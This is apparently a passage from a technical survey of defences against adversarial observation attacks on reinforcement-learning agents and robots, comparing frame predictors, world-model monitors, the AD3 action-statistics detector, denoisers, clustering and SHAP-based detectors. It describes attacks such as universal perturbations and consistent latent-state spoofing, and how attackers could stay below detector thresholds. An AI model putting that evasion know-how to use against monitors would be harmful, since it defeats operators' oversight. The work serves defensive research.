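The method works best when recent frames and actions determine the next frame, as they mostly do in Atari games. Oh and colleagues found that their networks had difficulty with *Seaquest*, where new objects enter from the left or right at random. The predicted objects had reasonable shapes and movements but did not necessarily match the ones in the game. If the real object is an enemy, the policy may react to it in the observed frame and not in the predicted one, which produces the false alarm in the last row of the table. If the agent then acted on the predicted frame, it would ignore a real threat.

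Small objects are also hard to predict because omitting one adds little squared error. Training therefore does little to make the predictor draw a bullet in *Space Invaders*, even though the policy may need to dodge it. Some events also depend on more history than the predictor receives. The enemies in *Space Invaders* move once every nine steps, so a network that receives only four frames cannot predict when they will next move. A recurrent version predicted these moves better but sometimes misplaced objects by one or two pixels.

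Physical scenes add lighting, clutter and objects absent from the training data, so Lin and colleagues limited their claim to simulations and controlled physical settings. They suggested training the policy and the predictor together, so that the policy learns to tolerate flaws in the predicted frames. Video models have improved greatly since then, but their predictions can still be poor in unfamiliar scenes. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) tested a video model with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, using 50 recorded movements under unfamiliar conditions. Under new lighting, the predicted video got worse over time. The method also estimates the model's uncertainty in each part of the image, which rose as the arm approached an unfamiliar object. A detector could use such an estimate to give less weight to unreliable parts of the prediction, although an attacker might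 then try to make the prediction look unreliable.

The detector can also miss an attack when earlier frames were perturbed. Lin and colleagues argued that a perturbation designed to fool the policy should have little effect on the frame predictor, which is a different network with a different task. Their 200-frame test supports this for an attacker who does not know about the detector. The argument is weaker for the policy's own input, because three of the four frames in the "predicted" stack are stored observations, all of which are perturbed under a continuous attack. If those frames alone change the policy's choice, both stacks can lead to the same wrong action, and the distance will be small.

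Predictors can also be attacked. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies an attacker who has the weights of an agent's world model, which can also serve as a predictor. The attacker can shift the model's internal summary of an observation towards that of a different state, so that planning starts from the wrong state. A second attack makes an object's movement no longer match the agent's action. These attacks show that predictors are not generally robust to small perturbations. They do not contradict the 2017 result, which concerned perturbations aimed only at the policy.

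A false history can be even harder to detect if it is consistent. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a world model whose developers proposed using its one-step prediction error, or "surprise", as an alarm signal. The model predicts a compact numerical summary of the next image, called a latent state, rather than the pixels. In 498 test clips, the attack made a block appear 17 pixels from its true position. When the attack altered a single frame, surprise rose by a factor of 23 to 132 and the signal flagged every clip. When it altered every frame so that the false block moved plausibly, surprise rose by a factor of only 2.8 to 5.6, and the signal caught 42 to 59% of clips at a false-positive rate of 5%.

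Comparing actions instead of latent states would not remove this weakness. Once the false block is in the stored frames, a good predictor will continue the block's false path, and the policy will choose much the same action for the predicted and observed frames. As with the false ball, the attack is easiest to detect from the jump at its start, and there may be no jump if it begins with the first frame.

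Prediction also cannot check inputs that the model never predicts. LeWorldModel plans towards an image of the desired result, which stays fixed while the agent acts. *Spoofing the Latent State* points out that an attacker can alter this goal image without causing any surprise, because the model does not predict it.

### World models as monitors of robots

Agents increasingly learn a world model during normal training, and a detector can use that model as its predictor with little extra work. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) applied this idea to DreamerV2, an agent that trains largely on sequences generated by its own world model. One of its tests removes the model's memory of earlier steps and measures how much the current observation alone contributes to the model's estimate of the current state. Like most later work on world-model monitors, this method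 is meant to detect unexpected changes in the environment rather than attacks.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used the newer DreamerV3. At each step, their monitor predicts the next 16 observations, waits for the real ones and averages the absolute differences:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} |\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|$$

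Small deviations can build up over the longer horizon, but the score for a given step is complete only 16 steps later. Visual foresight can raise an alarm before the agent acts on the suspicious frame.

In one of Domberg and Schildbach's experiments, someone hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it flew around a square. The prediction error peaked clearly at that moment, although the signal was noisier than in simulation. In a simulated robot arm, a fault in the elbow joint raised the smoothed error from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but the error had already reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the arm picked up a ball normally. No fixed threshold could catch the fault without also flagging the normal grasp. The researchers also found that noise completely hid some changes in the average error, and they suggest monitoring individual measurements or small groups of them.

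These experiments also show that a detector that measures only prediction error cannot determine how the drone should respond. A blow from a broomstick and a false position reading can produce the same mismatch, but the drone needs to act on its new observation after the blow, and to ignore the observation and rely on its prediction after the false reading. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) combines the detection of unfamiliar situations with automatic retraining. Retraining makes sense after a mechanical change, but it could teach an attacked robot to trust false data.

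Several monitors from 2026 protect robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained video model to predict the result of the robot's next planned movements as a latent representation. A second network, trained on recordings labelled only as successes or failures, uses the series of predictions to estimate whether the task will fail. Unlike the similarly named visual foresight, this method does not compare its predictions with what the camera later records.

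*Foresight* achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78 on three simulated benchmarks. The lowest figure came from household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, where the best competing method reached 0.64. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the alarm setting that gave the best result in cross-validation. On real robots, the version that read the whole series had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.93, while a version that judged each step separately was close to chance at 0.50 to 0.59, which strongly supports using sequences. But the method did not always transfer between policies. A detector trained on one robot policy had an AUC of only 0.56 on a second policy that could recover from its mistakes. The video model also takes a lot of computing time, which may rule it out for fast-moving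 robots.

Other monitors use prediction in different ways:

- *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) is closest to visual foresight. It predicts the latent state at the end of a short series of movements and scores how poorly the observed result fits. It trains only on successful demonstrations. Across four surgery-like tasks with twenty kinds of failure, it detected more failures from the wrist camera than the methods it was compared with, at a low rate of false alarms.
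- *FARM* (2026) leaves a pretrained robot world model unchanged and trains a small network to find signs of failure in its internal predictive states.
- Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine a detector of current failures with a forecast of the risk from the robot's proposed action, so that a warning can come before the robot moves.

These tests all measure failure detection, so their results cannot serve as detection rates for adversarial inputs. When a robot drops a cup, its camera accurately shows the failure, but an attacked camera may show a success that never happened. The monitor usually reads the same camera as the policy, so the attack reaches both. Even an accurate forecast does not guarantee a correct action. *BadWAM* (2026) describes small perturbations that disrupt the link between the future a robot model predicts and the action it chooses.

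Recent attack detectors use temporal and physical consistency in other ways. *AD²* (2026) protects self-driving systems with a network that compares consecutive camera frames without predicting one. Unlike visual foresight, it needs examples of attacks for training, because it classifies each input as clean driving or one of three known attacks.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera image with the robot's joint readings. It converts the readings into a mask over the image and scores how much the visual features disagree with that mask. If the score exceeds a threshold, it ranks the parts of the image by how much they contribute to the disagreement. It then hides them from the policy one at a time until the score is low enough or the method reaches a set limit. The robot acts on the rest of the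 current image, so the method does not need to predict the scene. Random events and attacked earlier frames should therefore affect it less than they affect visual foresight, but an attacker who could also falsify the joint readings might make the two sources agree.

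## Checking sequences of actions and states

A detector can also check temporal coherence without predicting images, by testing whether the agent's actions follow one another in the usual way, whether its observations do, or whether each observation fits the observation and action before it. The simplest of these detectors, AD3, needs only a small table of how often one action follows another. Tekgul and Marchal proposed it after finding that universal perturbations often defeated visual foresight.

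### Universal perturbations against visual foresight

To build a universal perturbation, the attacker records one episode of normal play and copies the agent's network. The attacker keeps the states where the agent's preference among actions is clearer than average, since a wrong action there is more likely to matter. Starting with a blank pattern, the attacker then goes through these states. Whenever the pattern fails to change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest further change that succeeds and trims the result to the limit $\epsilon$. The process stops once the pattern changes the agent's action in 95% of the states.

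Tekgul and Marchal call this attack UAP-S when each of the four frames in the agent's input has its own pattern, and UAP-O when all four share one. A third attack, OSFW(U), averages the gradient over the recorded states and takes the sign of the average. It adapts an earlier attack, OSFW, which recomputes the average in every episode.

For a DQN agent playing *Pong*, preparing the perturbation took about 5 seconds for OSFW(U), 36 seconds for UAP-S and 138 seconds for UAP-O. Adding it during play took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM on the same agent. OSFW takes several seconds to compute its perturbation during the game, so the attacker would have to pause the game or miss about 100 decisions. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ on the 0-to-1 scale, all these attacks destroyed the agents' performance in *Pong*, *Freeway* and *Breakout*, except for one of the three *Freeway* agents.

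The table shows average returns over ten episodes for DQN agents at $\epsilon = 0.02$, with and without visual foresight. Without an attack, the undefended agent scores 21 in *Pong* and 34 in *Freeway*.

| Attack | *Pong*, undefended | *Pong*, visual foresight | *Freeway*, undefended | *Freeway*, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −19.9 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −20.8 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 24.0 |
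| UAP-O | −20.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| OSFW | −21.0 | −19.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −20.5 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Visual foresight recovered part of the return under UAP-S and UAP-O but almost none under the two OSFW attacks. This pattern was less consistent at other perturbation sizes. At 0.01, the defended *Freeway* agent scored at least 20 points under every attack, while at 0.05, the defended *Pong* agent lost by 14 points under UAP-O.

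Tekgul and Marchal note that the method depends on its frame predictor and threshold. Another likely reason is that the predicted and observed inputs share the stored frames, which also contain the perturbation.

They also tested a policy trained to keep its actions stable under perturbations of up to 1/255, or about 0.004. In *Pong* it kept its full score under perturbations of 0.01 but lost heavily under every attack at 0.02.

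### How AD3 works

AD3 ignores the image and looks only at the agent's actions. In normal play, the chance of each action given the last one is much the same from one episode to the next, and Tekgul and Marchal observed that attacks disturb this pattern. The detector works in four steps:

1. The agent plays $k_1$ episodes in a safe environment. AD3 counts which action follows which and turns the counts into a table of probabilities.
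2. The agent plays another $k_2$ safe episodes. AD3 builds a separate table for each episode, measures at each step how far it diverges from the learned one, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of these values.
3. In use, AD3 updates the current episode's table after every action. It ignores the first $t_1$ steps, when the table rests on too few actions.
4. It raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold for a set share of a window of $t_2$ steps.

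The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. One way to apply it to a whole table is

$$D = \sum_a q(a) \sum_b q(b \mid a)\, \ln\frac{q(b \mid a)}{p(b \mid a)}$$

Here $p(b \mid a)$ is the learned probability that action $b$ follows action $a$, and $q(b \mid a)$ is the same probability in the current episode. The weight $q(a)$ is the share of steps at which the last action was $a$. A pair of actions that never occurred in safe play would make the sum infinite, so every cell of the learned table needs at least a small positive value.

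Suppose an agent can only move left or right, and in safe play it repeats its last action 90% of the time. In a new clean episode it repeats 88% of the time, after either action. The divergence is

$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.90} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.10} \approx 0.002$$

If an attack makes the agent repeat its last action only half the time, the divergence rises to

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

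A threshold of 0.01 separates the two easily. But the divergence of a clean episode also depends on its length, because a table built from few actions differs from the learned one by chance. With $A$ actions and $n$ steps, this chance divergence averages roughly $A(A-1)/(2n)$. For two actions, that is 0.05 after 20 steps, five times the threshold, and 0.0025 after 400 steps.

### Why AD3 needs a sustained attack

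The current table covers the whole episode, so clean steps dilute attacked ones. If the attack in the example affects only one step in ten, the agent repeats its last action 86% of the time overall, and the divergence is 0.008, which is below the threshold. Attacking a tenth as many steps reduces the divergence to about a sixtieth, because for small changes the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

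AD3 also takes time to detect an attack that starts late. If the attack begins after 1,000 clean steps and continues without a break, the divergence reaches 0.01 after about 127 attacked steps. With the settings that Tekgul and Marchal used for *Pong* (90% of a 200-step window), the alarm comes another 180 steps later. The total delay is about 20 seconds at 15 decisions a second. Even if the attack starts with the game, those settings prevent an alarm for roughly the first 40 seconds, because AD3 also skips the first 400 steps.

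Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD3 could attack less often, though this would do less damage. The attacker could also perturb a few observations to lure the agent into a particular state. Neither method requires access to the detector's table.

### What AD3 detected

The tests covered five attacks at $\epsilon = 0.01$ on agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. Precision and recall here are measured per episode, with ten episodes per setup.

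| Game | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| *Freeway* | Recall 0.8 for FGSM, otherwise perfect | Perfect | Recall 0.5 for OSFW and 0.6 for OSFW(U), otherwise perfect |
| *Breakout* | Precision 0.7 and recall 1.0 for four attacks, both 0.2 for OSFW(U) | Recall 0.8 for UAP-S, otherwise perfect | Perfect for FGSM; precision 0.8 and recall 1.0 for OSFW, UAP-S and UAP-O |

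In *Freeway*, AD3 raised no false alarms in any of the 15 setups and detected every attacked episode in 12 of them. In the other three, it missed some attacked episodes. The attacks in those three setups changed a small share of the agent's actions, as low as 20 to 30% in some episodes. Under OSFW(U), the PPO agent's average return stayed high, so at least some of the misses did little harm.

*Breakout* was harder because an attacked game could end within 112 steps, so AD3 had to start checking for attacks after 60, when the table was still unstable. If the DQN tests used ten attacked and ten clean games, a precision of 0.7 with full recall means about four false alarms in the clean games.

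The perfect scores are probably a little optimistic. For each game and agent, Tekgul and Marchal searched for the settings with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That search requires attacked episodes, and the best settings for *Breakout* differ greatly from those for *Pong*. An operator with only clean data could set the threshold but could not tune the other settings this way.

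They also measured how often the DQN agent lost at *Pong*, counting a game as not lost if AD3 raised an alarm before the end. By this rule, the agent with AD3 lost no games, while the agent with visual foresight lost every game under the two OSFW attacks. The rule favours AD3, since an alarm suspends the game but does not help the agent win it.

### Detecting and denoising a robot's readings

AD3 needs a short list of possible actions, so it does not apply directly to a robot that sets continuous forces at its joints. For such robots, *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, checks the sequence of observations instead. It leaves the policy unchanged and adds a detector and a denoiser, which replaces any observation the detector flags.

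Both networks are recurrent autoencoders. An encoder with a memory reads the observations one by one and compresses them into the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution. The network draws a random sample from this distribution, and a decoder, also with a memory, turns the sample back into an observation. The detector raises an alarm when any single reading differs too much from its reconstruction:

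$$\max_i \lvert o_{t,i} - o'_{t,i} \rvert > C$$

Here $o_{t,i}$ is the $i$th reading at step $t$, $o'_{t,i}$ is its reconstruction and $C$ is the threshold. Because the test uses the largest difference, one altered reading can trigger an alarm even among the 376 readings of the largest robot. Unlike a frame predictor's input, this network's input includes the current observation, so the attack can affect its output. The network does not receive the agent's actions.

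The detector trains only on normal runs, 10,000 or 20,000 per robot with 1,000 observations each. The denoiser needs attacked observations, which the researchers made by altering the recorded data so that no robot had to run under attack and risk a fall. They also needed attacked data to choose $C$, which they adjusted until the detector missed almost no attacks and then tuned to maximize the F1 score.

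The tests used five simulated robots, each with a PPO policy and a policy trained with TD3, a method for continuous control. The four attacks differ in how they choose the false observation:

- The opposite attack moves the policy's action as far as possible from the original one.
- The Q-function attack looks for the action with the lowest estimated future reward.
- The optimal attack uses a second policy, trained to choose the most harmful perturbations.
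- The enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions and alters the observation so that the robot takes the first of them.

All four attacks perturbed the input only when the agent's estimated future reward was low, to do as much damage as possible with few perturbations. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.075 to 0.15 on the scale of the robots' readings, so it can't be compared with the pixel values used for Atari. The table gives the lowest average reward under any of the four attacks and the defended agent's reward without an attack.

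| Robot and policy | Undefended, worst attack | Defended, worst attack | Defended, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 267 | 2,219 | 3,506 |
| Hopper, PPO | 217 | 2,615 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 187 | 4,005 | 4,712 |
| Walker2d, PPO | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,935 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 274 | 3,765 | 7,634 |
| Ant, TD3 | −893 | 2,137 | 5,804 |
| Ant, PPO | −351 | 1,042 | 5,538 |
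| Humanoid, TD3 | 420 | 4,042 | 5,438 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 396 | 1,695 | 4,429 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, including those with the optimal and enchanting attacks, which the denoiser was not trained on. But the PPO agents for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid still lost more than 60% of their normal reward under the worst attack.

Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91 to 100% of the original policy's reward. The detector's false-positive rate on clean observations was at most 5%, or up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. These do little harm because the denoiser usually returns something close to the true observation. Under attack, detection was weakest for the PPO policy on Hopper, where the F1 score fell to 0.82 although the detector missed almost no adversarial observations. This implies a precision of about 0.7, so roughly three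 alarms in ten were false.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, which trains the policy itself against a learned attacker. The two were about equal under attack, as the new defence had a higher average reward in six of ten cases and a higher worst-case reward in five. Without an attack, the new defence did better in nine of the ten cases and was almost level with ATLA in the other, the PPO policy on Hopper.

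They also tested an adaptive attacker, who has access to both networks and tries to fool the denoiser and policy together without alerting the detector. Compared with the earlier attacks, changes in reward ranged from a 28% fall to a 63% rise, with rises in 23 of the 40 combinations. The researchers suggest that the random sampling and the need to fool several networks at once make the attack harder.

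That is plausible, but an attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can still use the original attack. So the rises suggest that the adaptive attack was far from the strongest one possible. The appendix gives another reason to doubt the attack's strength, since its formulas reward the attacker for moving the detector's reconstruction away from the clean observation, while avoiding an alarm requires keeping it close to the altered observation.

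### Motion between video frames

Detectors for attacked video also check for continuity between observations. *AdvIT* (Xiao and colleagues, 2019) finds attacked frames using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of an image has moved from one frame to the next. According to *PAT*, a paper on detecting attacked videos, the detector uses the flow to construct the current frame from the previous one, then runs the target network to check that the result is consistent.

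Xiao and colleagues report that detection took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. An Atari agent makes a decision about every 0.07 seconds, so the fastest detections would finish before the next decision, but the slowest would delay an alarm by about six decisions. They also report that the detection rate stayed almost the same against a strong adaptive attack.

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) likewise compares adjacent frames, then uses denoising filters across space and time to reduce the perturbation. A simpler check described in *PAT* labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. This suits a video classifier, because a clip of someone swimming should keep the same label throughout, but it suits an agent badly because the right action can change at any step.

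Optical flow avoids that problem but leaves out the agent's action. A detector that used only flow would therefore miss the paddle that moves the wrong way in the ball game, or a drone that turns left while its camera shows the scene of a gentle right turn. A detector could compare the measured flow with the flow the chosen action should produce, but it would then need a model of how actions affect the image.

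### Clusters of normal transitions

A detector can include the action by judging a whole transition (the state, the action taken, the next state and the reward). Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, treat an attack as a change of context. To the agent, the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state, as if the rules of the environment had changed.

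Their method records transitions during normal operation and writes each one as a list of numbers. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts these lists into $k$ clusters and finds the centre of each. At run time, the detector measures the distance from each new transition to the nearest centre and stops the agent if that distance exceeds the cluster's threshold. This reduces many variables to one number per step and needs no model of the environment.

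In a 3-by-3 maze, checking transitions reveals an attack that checking states alone misses. Whenever the agent enters the centre square, the attacker reports the square above it. Both squares occur in normal operation, so the reported state looks normal. But the agent appears to have moved two squares in one step, which never happens normally, so the transition detector's distance rises sharply.

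The main tests covered a 10-by-10 grid and three simple control tasks with two to six variables: mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill; cart-pole, where a cart balances a pole; and acrobot, where a jointed arm swings itself up. With 1,024 clusters and the built-in thresholds, detection rates ranged from 61% for one attack in mountain car to 100% for several attacks in the grid.

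These thresholds are a weak point because each is the average distance of a cluster's members from its centre. Many clean transitions therefore lie beyond it, about half if the distances are spread evenly around the average. The grid is an exception because it has so few possible transitions that 1,024 clusters can match them all exactly, and the detector then works much like a list of permitted moves. For the other tasks, the AUC is more informative because it covers all thresholds. It was above 0.8 for every attack in the grid and cart-pole, but lower for some attacks in mountain car and acrobot.

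Majadas and colleagues attribute the poor results in mountain car to small variations between transitions. The distance measure may also contribute, because it adds up raw differences. The car's position covers a range of 1.8 and its velocity only 0.14, so without rescaling, even a large relative error in velocity barely changes the distance.

In the tests, some attacks drove the agent into unfamiliar states and then stopped. The detector flagged the later transitions, which were genuine but unlike the training data, and these alarms were scored as false positives. An operator might still want them, since the attack put the agent off course. More exploration while recording the normal data would make such states familiar and reduce the alarms.

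### Learned models of the dynamics

Clustering becomes impractical when there are too many kinds of transition to cover. A learned dynamics model instead predicts the next state from the current state and action. A probabilistic model also predicts how far the result is likely to vary, and a detector can take this into account:

$$\mathrm{score}_t = \sum_i \frac{(s_{t+1,i} - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

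Here $s_{t+1,i}$ is the $i$th variable of the next state, $\mu_i$ is its predicted value and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation. Suppose the model predicts that a drone's height will be 10.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of 10.5 is five standard deviations away and adds 25 to the score. In gusty wind the standard deviation might be 0.5, and the same reading would add only 1. Visual foresight predicts a single frame, so it cannot adjust the score for uncertainty in this way, which is one reason an unexpected enemy causes a false alarm.

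Most of this work concerns changes in the environment rather than attacks. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, adapted common reinforcement-learning tasks to include changes in dynamics of different types and sizes. Their detector uses a recurrent network that can estimate any percentile of the next value. The detector feeds the network's predictions back in as inputs and monitors the resulting errors.

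Haider, Roscher and colleagues report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that their method outperformed detection methods from related fields in test scenarios they designed themselves. Gardille and Ahmad applied a model of normal transitions to a driving simulator in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (2023). They report a low false-positive rate but describe the tests as preliminary.

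*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) combines an autoencoder for transitions with conformal prediction, which ranks each new score against scores from clean data. This can limit the false alarm rate if new clean data resemble the old, but an attacker can still evade detection by keeping scores below the threshold.

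*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how well two learned models support a transition and its reversal. It covers corrupted observations as well as faulty actions and changed dynamics, which makes it more relevant to attacks. It also warns that a model's errors tend to grow late in a run and when a robot touches something. A detector can therefore seem to catch an anomaly that had no effect, unless the test subtracts the error growth that would have occurred without the anomaly.

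Detection also depends on which variables are modeled together. If an attacker delays one input, as Xiong and Chang did, separate dynamics models for the camera and the numerical readings might detect only the jump when the delay starts. A single model of both inputs could detect the mismatch between them for as long as the delay lasts.

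## Shapley values and how an attack changes them

Explanation-based detectors usually rely on SHAP values, which estimate how far each input moved the policy's output up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived them from the Shapley value in game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the policy's inputs as the members and its output as the winnings.

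### Dividing a decision among its inputs

How much an input contributes often depends on what else the policy knows. The Shapley value therefore adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes when input $i$ joins, and averages that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

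$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. The term $f(S)$ is the policy's output given only the inputs in $S$, so the square bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains one of the other two inputs, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both.

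A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the average output over the values the missing inputs might take, given the known ones.

Suppose a drone's policy sets the yaw rate from two inputs, a depth image and the bearing to the goal. The rate is in degrees per second, positive for a right turn and negative for a left turn. The drone needs to turn right to avoid an obstacle on its left, but the goal is slightly to the left. The attacker alters only the depth image.

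| Inputs the policy knows | Clean output | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Depth image only | 30 | −20 |
| Bearing only | −10 | −10 |
| Both | 15 | −28 |

Two inputs can join in only two orders, so each value is the average of two changes. On the clean input,

$$\phi_{\text{depth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(30 - 0) + (15 - (-10))\big] = 27.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{bearing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-10 - 0) + (15 - 30)\big] = -12.5$$

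Under attack, the same calculation gives

$$\phi_{\text{depth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-20 - 0) + (-28 - (-10))\big] = -19$$

$$\phi_{\text{bearing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-10 - 0) + (-28 - (-20))\big] = -9$$

Each pair adds up to the policy's output, since 27.5 − 12.5 = 15 and −19 − 9 = −28. The bearing's value also moved, from −12.5 to −9, although the attacker never touched the bearing. It moved because adding the bearing lowered the output by 15 with the clean image but by only 8 with the altered one. A shift in one input's value therefore doesn't prove that someone altered that input.

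Lundberg and Lee call the summing property local accuracy. The output equals $\phi_0$ plus all the SHAP values, where $\phi_0$ is the output when none of the policy's inputs are known (zero in this example). They showed that only one additive way of dividing the output has local accuracy and two other properties: a missing input receives a value of zero, and an input's value does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

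Hickling and colleagues checked the sum during a simulated flight and found that the Shapley values for the drone's depth image, bearing and distance to the goal added up to its yaw output, apart from a small constant gap. They interpreted the gap as the policy's tendency to turn slightly left without any input, which corresponds to $\phi_0$.

### From exact values to DeepSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of the inputs, and $|F|$ inputs have $2^{|F|}$ subsets. Hickling and colleagues' drone receives depth images with 163,840 pixel values per decision, so the number of subsets has more than 49,000 digits. Even 48 inputs have about 281 trillion subsets, which would take nine years to evaluate at a million per second. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in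 every case.

Approximations usually treat the inputs as independent, so they may fill in missing inputs with values that don't fit the known ones. For example, they might combine an image of a column straight ahead with a bearing recorded in open space. The policy may never have received such a combination, and part of the explanation then describes how it behaves on inputs that cannot occur.

Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It works with any model but needs many runs. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of a handwritten digit, whose image is far smaller than the drone's.

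DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the structure of the neural network. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares every unit's value on the current input with its value on a reference input. For a unit that adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier of each input is simply its weight. For an activation function that turns $z$ into $y$, the multiplier is the change in $y$ divided by the change in $z$:

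$$m = \frac{y - y_{\text{ref}}}{z - z_{\text{ref}}}$$

Starting from the output, DeepSHAP multiplies these numbers along each path back to an input and adds the paths together. The result, $m_i$, gives the approximate SHAP value:

$$\phi_i \approx m_i\,(x_i - x_{i,\text{ref}})$$

DeepSHAP's approximation can introduce error even in a single unit. Suppose a unit adds two inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. On the reference input the sum is 4, so the output is 4. On the current input, $x_1$ is 3 lower and $x_2$ is 2 lower, so the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The output has fallen by 4 and the sum by 5, so DeepSHAP uses a multiplier of 0.8 and assigns −2.4 to $x_1$ and −1.6 to $x_2$. The exact Shapley values are −2.5 and −1.5. Both pairs add up to −4, but DeepSHAP divides the total slightly differently. Such errors can build up over many layers, so the uniqueness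 result for exact values does not guarantee that DeepSHAP's values are accurate.

An ordinary gradient would have missed this change. The unit is switched off at the current input values, so a tiny change to either input has no effect and the gradient is zero. DeepSHAP captures the change because it compares the unit's output at the current input values with its output at the reference.

### The background sample

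Every SHAP value is measured relative to a baseline, which the background sample determines. In Lundberg and Lee's derivation, the reference input stands for the average input. In practice, the operator supplies a set of ordinary observations as the background sample, and the software usually explains the input against each of them and averages the results.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the exact value is

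$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the input's weight and $\mathrm{E}[x_i]$ is its average in the background. Suppose the bearing has a weight of −1 and currently stands at 10 degrees. If the average bearing in the background is 0, the SHAP value is −10. If the background comes from a stretch of flight with an average bearing of 20 degrees, the value is +10. The policy and the observation are identical, yet the bearing now appears to push the drone the other way. The constant gap that Hickling and colleagues saw depends on the background in the same way, because $\phi_0$ is the average output over that sample. A background with more left turns would make the drone look more inclined to turn left.

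A detector trained with one background sample can therefore misclassify inputs when the values are computed with another. The operator should fix the sample before training, keep it free of attacked observations and draw it from the range of situations the agent will meet. Hickling and colleagues used 30 states for one of their detectors. If the bearing has a standard deviation of 15 degrees, its average over 30 independent states typically differs from the true average by about 2.7 degrees. A larger sample reduces this error but takes longer to process at every step.

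### Why an attack should change the explanation

Local accuracy guarantees some shift whenever an attack changes the output. With a fixed background, $\phi_0$ stays the same, so the changes in the SHAP values must add up to the change in the output. It follows that

$$\sum_i |\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)| \;\ge\; |f(x') - f(x)|$$

In the drone example, the output falls by 43. The Shapley value for depth falls by 46.5 and the one for bearing rises by 3.5, so the total movement is 50. However faint the perturbation is, the total must be at least 43, because this minimum depends on the change in output and not on the size of the pixel changes. But the movement could be spread over many pixels. A change of 43 divided evenly over 163,840 pixels is less than 0.0003 per pixel.

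A shift in Shapley values helps a detector only if it makes the explanation unusual. The detector receives −19 and −9, not the 27.5 and −12.5 that the clean input would have produced, and a real obstacle on the right could also produce −19 and −9. Explanation-based detection therefore rests on a stronger hypothesis than the inequality, namely that an attacked decision depends on a different mixture of features from any normal decision, even when the decision itself looks ordinary.

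Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a reason to expect an attack to change Shapley values. They build on a distinction between robust features, such as a car's wheels, and fragile patterns that help a network predict the label but that people do not notice. A small perturbation can change the fragile patterns but not the wheels, so the network's decision on an attacked picture should depend more on fragile patterns than usual. In one of their examples, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. The explanation kept some features typical of cars and gained some typical of cats. They call their interpretation of this mixture speculative.

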